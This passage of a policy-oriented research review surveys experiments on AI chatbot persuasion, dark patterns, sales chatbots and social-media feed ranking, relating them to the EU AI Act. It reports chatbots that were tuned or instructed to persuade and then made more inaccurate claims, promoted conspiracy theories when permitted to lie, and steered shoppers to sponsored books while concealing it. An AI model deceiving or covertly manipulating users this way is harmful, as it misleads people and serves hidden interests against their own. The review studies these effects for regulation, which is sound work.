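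**Model scale.** Larger models tended to be more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But this pattern came mainly from open models, which the researchers had all prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models prepared by the companies that made them, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which are both probably much larger.

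**Post-training** is the work developers do to shape how a model answers after it has learned from its initial mass of text. The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025 were about the same size but had different post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. The researchers' trend line predicts a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation.

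The researchers also tried to train models specifically for persuasion. Teaching a model to imitate the most successful conversations from their first experiment made no clear difference. A second method worked better. They used 56,283 further conversations to train a reward model, which scored possible replies by how much each would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

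With this addition, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need a frontier model or its developer's permission. Rules that cover only the largest models would not apply to that person.

**Prompting.** In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which was 2.3 points, or 27%, more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Both may still work better when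 humans use them.

To personalise the messages, the researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on personal data such as age, ideology and party. None of these methods added more than one point. This agrees with most research on targeted messages, and the sample was large enough to show that the gain is small but not zero.

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive setting for every factor would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These figures describe a system deliberately built to persuade, so they provide little evidence about the effect of an ordinary assistant without such instructions.

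### Dense facts and falling accuracy

Some chatbots may have persuaded better because they made more factual claims. The instruction to use facts suggested this explanation to Hackenburg and colleagues, who counted the checkable claims in the conversations with the help of GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

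The claims were mostly true. An AI fact-checker, which agreed closely with human ones, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose:

- The facts instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, which made the model more persuasive, lowered the share by about 13 points.
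- Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered it by 2 points in the open models.

In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. In the average condition they made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones added to the persuasive effect. Telling one model to make up information also did not make it more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It seems more likely that a chatbot instructed to give many supporting facts starts to include inaccurate ones.

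Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception much more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. Both versions changed average belief substantially, and the one arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. People who talked to the chatbot arguing for the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked to the one arguing against it.

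More encouragingly, large changes of belief in the same experiments were more common after debunking, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading chatbot. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. So developers can greatly reduce this danger if they choose to.

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that the persuasion experiments are good news for human rationality because evidence and argument turned out to be crucial to persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Both points have merit, but few people can inspect 22 claims in a nine-minute chat, and a participant persuaded by an invented statistic is still responding sensibly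 to what looks like evidence.

As with a video feed, it is unclear whether such a chatbot's techniques would count as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive under the AI Act's manipulation ban. A company could train a chatbot by rewarding it only for changing minds, never ask it to lie, and end up with a product that misleads people several times per conversation.

### Doubts about the role of facts

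Lin and colleagues' experiments support the idea that facts make chatbots more persuasive. When they barred their chatbots from using facts and evidence, persuasiveness fell by more than half, PsyPost reports. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would itself make the model less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues reused the exact facts instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' study and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok a little more persuasive but clearly made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people with a plain instruction and 11.0% with the facts instruction.

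The researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had no association with changes in opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting a phone call to a state representative, had the strongest positive association, while rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes. These associations are hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because a chatbot may adapt to the person. For example, it might suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded and keep rebutting someone who isn't.

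Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. They randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts could also change a chatbot's tone or focus. Still, their study covered 707 issues, compared with two in Chen and colleagues' study. Most likely, adding facts makes many models more persuasive on many issues, but some newer models already use about as many as are useful.

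### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no sign that either was better overall.

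A near-zero difference between AI and human persuaders is compatible with the AI Trials Observatory's average of 0.45 SD, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The Observatory compares people who talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory with people who did not, while the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues compares the effect of an AI with the effect of a human. If a chatbot reduced a belief by 0.45 SD and a human persuader reduced it by 0.43 SD, the Observatory's method would give 0.45 and the meta-analysis would give 0.02.

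The two reviews also pool different material. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message rather than a conversation. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the topics included vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions. One of the studies measured only how persuasive people thought the messages were. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

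After accounting for the model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated the influence of several factors from only 12 results, and they warn that the pattern could come from overfitting, which means treating noise as a real pattern.

One of the seven studies was *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi and colleagues had people debate political topics with GPT-4 or another human. In some debates, GPT-4 received personal data about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study among research that stresses the outsized power of personalisation, but their own estimate of the effect, 0.4 points, is much more modest and comes from a far larger sample. Each of the comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues took from Salvi and colleagues involved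 only 300 people. Debates also differ from ordinary chats, so both results could be correct in their own settings.

Newer models are now more persuasive than even highly skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. Over nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved opinion by about 5 points more than these experts did, according to Tadepalli's summary. Participants often had to wait longer for a human partner, but the researchers found that this did not explain the gap.

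The written format probably favours AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and expression, and nobody types as fast as a language model. Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that AI could overtake elite persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. The reason for AI's advantage may not matter much to a regulator, since chatbots usually communicate in writing. A tie with human experts would not have been reassuring either, because a campaign can hire only a limited number of champion debaters.

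### From opinions to actions

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change what people do as well as how they answer questionnaires. Tadepalli notes that in the comparison with expert humans, AI also got people to give more real money to charity. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics in their 2026 *PNAS* article, *AI can persuade people to take political actions*.

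In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. The debunking chatbot greatly improved these posts, while the misleading one changed participants' beliefs but had little effect on what they wrote. People may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately come to suspect. If so, questionnaires could overstate how far false beliefs would spread from one user to the next.

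### Warnings, lessons and labels

People are harder to persuade when they suspect the chatbot of political bias, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Short, general warnings about AI also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) pooled all their team's experiments on such warnings. The warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI.

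Participants in these experiments who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so a cut of that size would leave a little over 4. The warnings therefore weaken persuasion but do not prevent it, and people who read one just before a chat may forget it in everyday use.

A longer lesson may also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model being trained. A chatbot then tried to persuade participants to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel. Compared with a video on the history of AI, the tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%.

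A 42% cut in the odds of persuading someone is a smaller percentage cut in the probability. If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded 50% of people, it would persuade about 37% instead. The result is also imprecise because there were only 274 participants, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Telling people only that they are dealing with AI seems to do much less. Earlier research reviewed by Fan and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reliably reduce their influence. The notice the AI Act requires from chatbots is much closer to a label than to a warning or a lesson, so there is little reason to expect it to make chatbots less persuasive.

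## Experiments on dark patterns and AI shopping assistants

Most of the political experiments measure answers to questionnaires. Studies of shopping and online consent record what people pick, pay for or agree to, and often find larger effects. Ordinary customers of a ticket site spent a fifth more when the site showed a fee late in the purchase, and in 2026 chatbots instructed to sell nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book.

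Much of this research concerns dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Most involve no AI, so the AI Act does not cover them, but they are relevant to risk tiers because a chatbot or recommender system can use the same techniques. Researchers have also used dark patterns to test disclosure, the remedy that low tiers rely on.

### Kinds of dark pattern

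Classifications vary and overlap, but these kinds are common:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Obstruction | A newspaper sells subscriptions online but accepts cancellations only by phone |
| Hidden information | A hotel's cleaning fee first appears on the payment page |
| Trick question | "Do you want to cancel?" appears above two buttons, "Cancel" and "Continue" |
| Preselection | An airline's booking form has travel insurance already ticked |
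| Visual interference | "Accept" is a bright green button and "Refuse" is pale grey text |
| Loaded language | The button for declining a discount reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" |
| False urgency | A travel site warns that one room is left when there are twenty |
| Nagging | An app asks for access to the user's contacts every time it opens |

Some of these also work in conversation, as when a companion chatbot answers "goodbye" with a plea to stay.

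### A dubious subscription

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They gave nearly 2,000 American adults a survey about privacy, then told them they would receive an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee, unless they declined. The plan did not exist and nobody paid anything, but participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

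One group could simply accept or decline the offer. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The button for accepting was marked "recommended", and anyone who refused had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. For a third group, the researchers added aggressive patterns. People who kept refusing had to view pages about identity theft, which a timer stopped them from skipping, and then answer a confusingly worded final question.

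In the plain version, 11.3% of people accepted the plan. Mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8% and aggressive ones to 41.9%, while a higher monthly price made no clear difference. The aggressive patterns also made people angry, but the mild ones did not. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer the mild patterns, which still more than doubled acceptance.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the patterns separately. The most effective were hidden information and trick questions, which leave people unaware of what they are agreeing to, and obstruction, which leaves them too tired to refuse. Loaded language and claims about a product's popularity worked moderately well, and urgent "act now" messages did not work.

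These acceptance rates are probably higher than a real shop would see, because participants agreed with a click and never took out a bank card. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* that some dark patterns are less effective when people have to take a separate step to pay. This offers little protection in shops that store customers' card details and sell with one click.

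### Hidden fees on a ticket site

A field experiment on the ticket resale site StubHub avoids this problem because its participants were real customers spending real money. For about ten days in August 2015, StubHub showed a random half of several million visitors full prices from the start. The other half saw prices without fees until the checkout page, where the site added about 15% plus any delivery costs.

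*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) reports that showing fees late in a ticket purchase increased spending per visitor by almost 21%. Visitors who saw the fees late were 14.1% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, partly because they chose better seats.

Many of them did notice the fee. They were about 45% less likely than the other group to complete a purchase once they reached the checkout. But far more of them had selected a ticket, and fewer than a quarter went back to look at other tickets after seeing the full price. Experience helped only a little, since late fees still raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten recorded visits to the site. When the experiment ended, StubHub switched all its customers to late fees.

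StubHub kept its sales rates confidential, so these figures are relative changes, not percentage points. If 2% of visitors normally bought a ticket, a 14.1% increase would mean one extra buyer for about every 350 visitors. Even so, the effect is large for a field experiment. Adverts are much less effective in everyday life because people scroll past them, but every ticket buyer has to go through the checkout.

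Disclosure also worked in the experiment. The group that saw full prices early spent less and chose cheaper seats. Early disclosure let them compare tickets by full price without having to calculate it themselves.

### Cookie banners

Consent to online tracking is a smaller decision, and people make it much less carefully. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 Americans to install a browser extension that showed them one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, whenever they reached a new site. Participants visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the sites wherever it could, so the choices had consequences.

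When the banner displayed every option equally, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in their own browsing. The researchers then removed "reject all" from the first screen, so that refusing took extra clicks. Rejections fell by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from 24% to about 6%, and by 9.4 points in people's own browsing, from 14% to about 5%. Only around half of the lost rejections became full acceptances, because some people closed the banner or accepted a few types of cookie instead.

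Changing the colour or order of the buttons moved acceptance by less than four points. A rule requiring a "Refuse" button would therefore achieve much more than rules specifying its exact shade.

Defaults also mattered. Just over half of participants thought that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat closing it as acceptance, so many people agree to tracking when they think they have refused it.

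Farronato and colleagues also estimated that, compared with current American practice, banners with clear options and a default of acceptance would benefit each user by about 60 cents a week. A single browser setting would be worth about another $3.70 a week, mostly because people would no longer spend time on banners. A design can thus eliminate most refusals and still do little harm to each person, at least if harm is valued this way. The estimate leaves out any effect of one person's data on other people's privacy.

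### When a changed choice is a worse choice

A design can change behaviour without being manipulative, as a clear product description does. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues proposed measuring whether a design makes people choose against their own preferences.

The experiment included 7,430 people in six European countries. Each participant first put a price on keeping their data from third parties. They then chose between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which involved selling their data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the participant had given, so anyone who took it contradicted their stated preference. Participants earned more if they chose consistently.

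With a neutral design, 38% of people made the inconsistent choice. Dark patterns raised this to 47%, and hiding the information about data protection had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. The researchers also tested a remedy that showed people a summary of their choice and asked them to confirm or change it. The rate stayed at 47%; people who misunderstand an offer will usually misunderstand a summary of it too.

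In a second experiment, the researchers assigned each person a value for data protection instead of asking for one. Hiding information then raised the share of inconsistent choices from 36% to 79%. They also built two versions of a page with emotional wording and a coloured button. Promoting the worse package raised the error rate by 18 points, while promoting the better one lowered it by 15. Judging the pages only by their techniques, or only by how much they changed behaviour, would have classed both as harmful.

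This is close to the standard in European consumer law. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice is unfair if it is deceptive, coercive or unprofessional and is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act's ban on manipulation contains a similar condition but also requires significant harm. A transaction test could therefore provide much of the proof for a consumer-law case, but the same result, a loss of €2.50, would fall far short of the harm the AI Act requires.

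### Who is susceptible

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Later research suggests that such differences are uncommon. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) found broad agreement that dark patterns change behaviour, although the size of the effect varies greatly. The effects were seldom linked to personal characteristics such as age or political affiliation. Zac and colleagues likewise found only weak evidence that income, education or age predicts who is susceptible.

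The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects only certain groups. If dark patterns affect nearly everyone about equally, the ban doesn't protect most of the people they affect. Limiting the ban to those groups still makes sense if the same mistake harms vulnerable people more, for example because they have less money.

Schaffner and colleagues also found that outside attempts to reduce the effects had mostly failed. In a paper on privacy dark patterns, Kugler, Strahilevitz and Chetty examined whether motivated consumers can protect themselves, as opponents of regulation often argue. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* summarises their conclusion as "knowledge isn't enough".

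### Chatbots with instructions to sell

An AI shopping assistant can steer people without layout tricks, because it chooses which products to describe and how to describe them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how much this can shift choices. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality.

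The experiment had five groups:

- **Search placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot recommended books and showed the sponsored ones first, but described all of them neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The same kind of chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot had the same aim, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
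- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Each person in the four chat groups talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

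| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first on a search page or in a chat made little difference. Instructing a chatbot to persuade people raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points compared with a chatbot that only placed those books first. The results did not differ significantly between models, so a shop could probably have got a similar result from any of them.

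Concealment lowered the rate by about 20 points, but it was still nearly double that of the search page. In the concealed group, 14.6% of people reported any bias, compared with 22.3% in the open persuasion group. A company that conceals persuasion gives up some sales but makes fewer customers suspicious, which is much the same trade-off as choosing mild dark patterns over aggressive ones.

### How the chatbots steered people

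Salvi and colleagues checked three other AI models' judgements against those of human readers, then had the models classify the sales techniques in the conversations. In the persuasion group, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They praised the sponsored book and linked it to the participant's tastes, but added caveats to the other books or described them flatly in a sentence or two.

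Criticizing the alternatives was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored book. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their techniques in response to each customer, but a causal link is plausible. Nearly every sponsored book received glowing praise, so praise could hardly explain why only some conversations succeeded.

Outright falsehoods were rare. Invented claims in a book's favour were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest, whereas the most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments made several inaccurate claims per conversation. A bookselling chatbot could promote one book with fewer false claims by saying a lot about it and little about the other four. Regulators would find it hard to call any single sentence deceptive, although the conversation as a whole misleads a customer who takes it for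 impartial advice.

### How much the label helped

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label together, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 12.5 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

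Even a fall of 12.5 points would have removed only a third of the chatbot's advantage over the search page, and the central estimate is that about 15% of the advantage was removed. General warnings about AI cut political persuasion by almost half in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so the bookselling result looks poor by comparison.

The difference may be that someone who distrusts a chatbot's argument about taxes can fall back on their existing opinion, while a shopper who distrusts its account of five unfamiliar books has none, and the label doesn't supply the missing information about the other four. Salvi and colleagues offer the related explanation that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. Detection accuracy was only 35.1% in a group with visible labels, which is consistent with that explanation.

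### What limits the result

Participants were choosing only an e-book. At the end, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and in every group between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created real conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often. Another possible explanation is that most participants had little reason to resist a suggestion, since around two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, whereas someone choosing a mortgage might resist much harder.

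The chatbots also redirected choices without increasing the number of people who wanted a book. Every option matched what the customer had asked for, and moving someone from one suitable thriller to another is easier than selling a thriller to someone who wants a cookbook. In contrast, people spent more in total when StubHub showed fees late in the purchase.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Most of those who had kept it were evidently content with their choice even after learning how they had come to make it. This is evidence against serious harm to individual customers, but not against harm to the authors and publishers whose books the chatbots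 talked down.

The chatbots had also been told to sell. In the chat placement group, the same models had no such instruction and described sponsored and other books in much the same way. The result therefore shows what a company could make an assistant do, but not how many companies do it. Companies have an incentive because AI models are expensive to run, and several firms are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. The experiment also did not cover repeated use, which could build customers' trust in an assistant or gradually make them suspicious of it.

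### Tiers whose only duty is disclosure

The AI Act's disclosure duty for chatbots would have changed little in this experiment, because people in all four chat groups could already see they were using a chatbot. The Act's notice does not include whether the chatbot serves the customer or a seller. Consumer law may require that information, but 55.5% of the labelled group, who received it, still chose a sponsored book.

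The StubHub result shows that disclosure can work when it gives customers the fact they need to compare products. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be a rule requiring it to describe sponsored and unsponsored products in equal detail. Such a rule would restrict design, like the proposed European ban on deceptive interfaces, and would go well beyond requiring a notice. Salvi and colleagues suggest other structural measures, such as separating recommendations from commercial objectives, independently auditing chatbots' instructions, and limiting the sales techniques chatbots may use.

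None of this proves that a bookselling chatbot belongs in a higher tier, since the customer at worst ends up with a slightly less suitable book. But the reason for the low tier is then the low stakes rather than the notice. The same notice would apply to an assistant selling loans or health supplements, where a bad choice could do far more harm. Salvi and colleagues did not test the notice with those products.

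## Field experiments on recommendation feeds

The AI Act places no specific duties on ordinary recommender systems. Experiments during the 2020 American election seemed to support this light treatment, because changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds had no measurable effect on their politics. Later experiments on X shifted political attitudes modestly. These results can both be right, because the best-known 2020 experiment switched the algorithm off for people who were already using it, and people who have found new accounts and opinions through an algorithm may keep them after it is switched off.

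### How engagement ranking works

When someone opens X, its software gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model predicts how likely this person is to take each of about sixty actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software then gives the post a score:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

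Each $p$ is the predicted probability of one action, and each $w$ is the weight X has chosen for that action. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X published in 2026, the weights include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

Suppose a woman follows a botanical garden and would tell any survey that she wants more of its pruning guides and fewer political insults. She likes some of the garden's posts but rarely has anything to say about them, whereas she often argues with insults. With invented probabilities and only three actions, the scores look like this:

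| | Weight | Pruning guide | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that she replies | 5 | 1% | 8% |
| Chance that she reports it | −234 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The insult ranks above the guide because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to 0.22, still higher than the guide's.

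Small changes would reverse the order. If the model predicted a 0.09% chance of a report on the insult instead of 0.05%, the guide would come first, but few people report a post for ordinary rudeness. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between accounts that follow each other. If the garden followed her back, its guide would score 0.30 and rank above the insult. So X's settings affect what she sees as much as her own behaviour does.

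Most major platforms use this kind of ranking, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Twitter, which became X later that year, was the first to publish its formula. Narayanan was glad that the formula didn't seem to include a prediction of whether users would pause over a post while scrolling, because rewarding pauses promotes posts that people can't help staring at. The 2026 version includes a small weight for each second of predicted viewing. Neither release included the trained model and the data behind it, so outsiders still can't work out why a particular post reached a particular person and have to compare feeds instead.

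### What engagement ranking promotes

Real feeds depart from what users say they want, at least on politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the Twitter feeds of 806 Americans over two weeks (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen them in either feed first.

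The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed noticeably more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). These differences are relative to the spread among tweets, so they don't measure how far anyone's opinions moved. Participants did report feeling worse about their opponents after reading the selected tweets, by 0.17 SD, but they answered immediately after each tweet.

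When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones (by 0.18 SD). So the problem in the two-post example seems mainly limited to political content, and the algorithm seems to do a passable job on everything else.

Milli and colleagues simulated one possible remedy, ranking the tweets in each person's feed by that person's stated preferences. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally wanted greatly reduced hostile content without this bias. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, while a platform has thousands.

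More recent audits of X also found that its algorithm departs from users' own choices. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 users about their values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values. The accounts users chose to follow did reflect their values, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

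The boost may also depend on the user's politics. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that, for left-leaning users, X's algorithmic feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological one (say, 3.6% of posts instead of 2%). It found no clear difference for right-leaning users.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

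To learn whether a steady supply of angry posts changes people, researchers have to alter their feeds and wait, because an audit can't show this. In 2020, a group of academics ran such experiments in partnership with Meta, and their first results came out in 2023.

In the central experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random share of consenting users from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on both platforms. The share of political and untrustworthy content rose on both platforms, while uncivil content fell on Facebook. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which means dislike of the opposing party and its supporters.

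The partnership's other experiments with feeds also found no change in attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. Removing reshared posts did not change opinions either.

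*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the latest of these studies, covers sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. These sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 23% of users received nearly 80% of this content. The researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. They again found no change in beliefs, polarisation or trust in the media. The heaviest consumers showed no change either, although the estimates for them are less precise.

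### The dispute over the 2020 results

The main objection is that the comparison group did not have a normal feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a different dataset from Meta, the paper estimates that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the ordinary algorithmic feed during this period.

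Guess and colleagues reported that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which some readers took as good news about the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of the difference may have come from the emergency changes, which Meta later withdrew.

This objection weakens the finding about content more than the finding about attitudes. It shows that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic feed, so the result may not apply to the algorithm people use in other years. But it is no evidence that the ordinary algorithm would have changed attitudes. The emergency changes also seem to have begun only on election day, more than a third of the way through the experiment.

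In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, raises further problems with the untrustworthy-sources study. The researchers removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, a small change given that people's attitudes have built up over decades. They also counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught it twice. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

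### Experiments that changed attitudes

Researchers without a platform's help can't change its algorithm, but they can use a browser extension to rearrange a feed before it appears on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these attitudes, called "hostile posts" here, made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

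After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts for another. Each group had its own comparison group. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly include zero, but the opposite treatments had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which means few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

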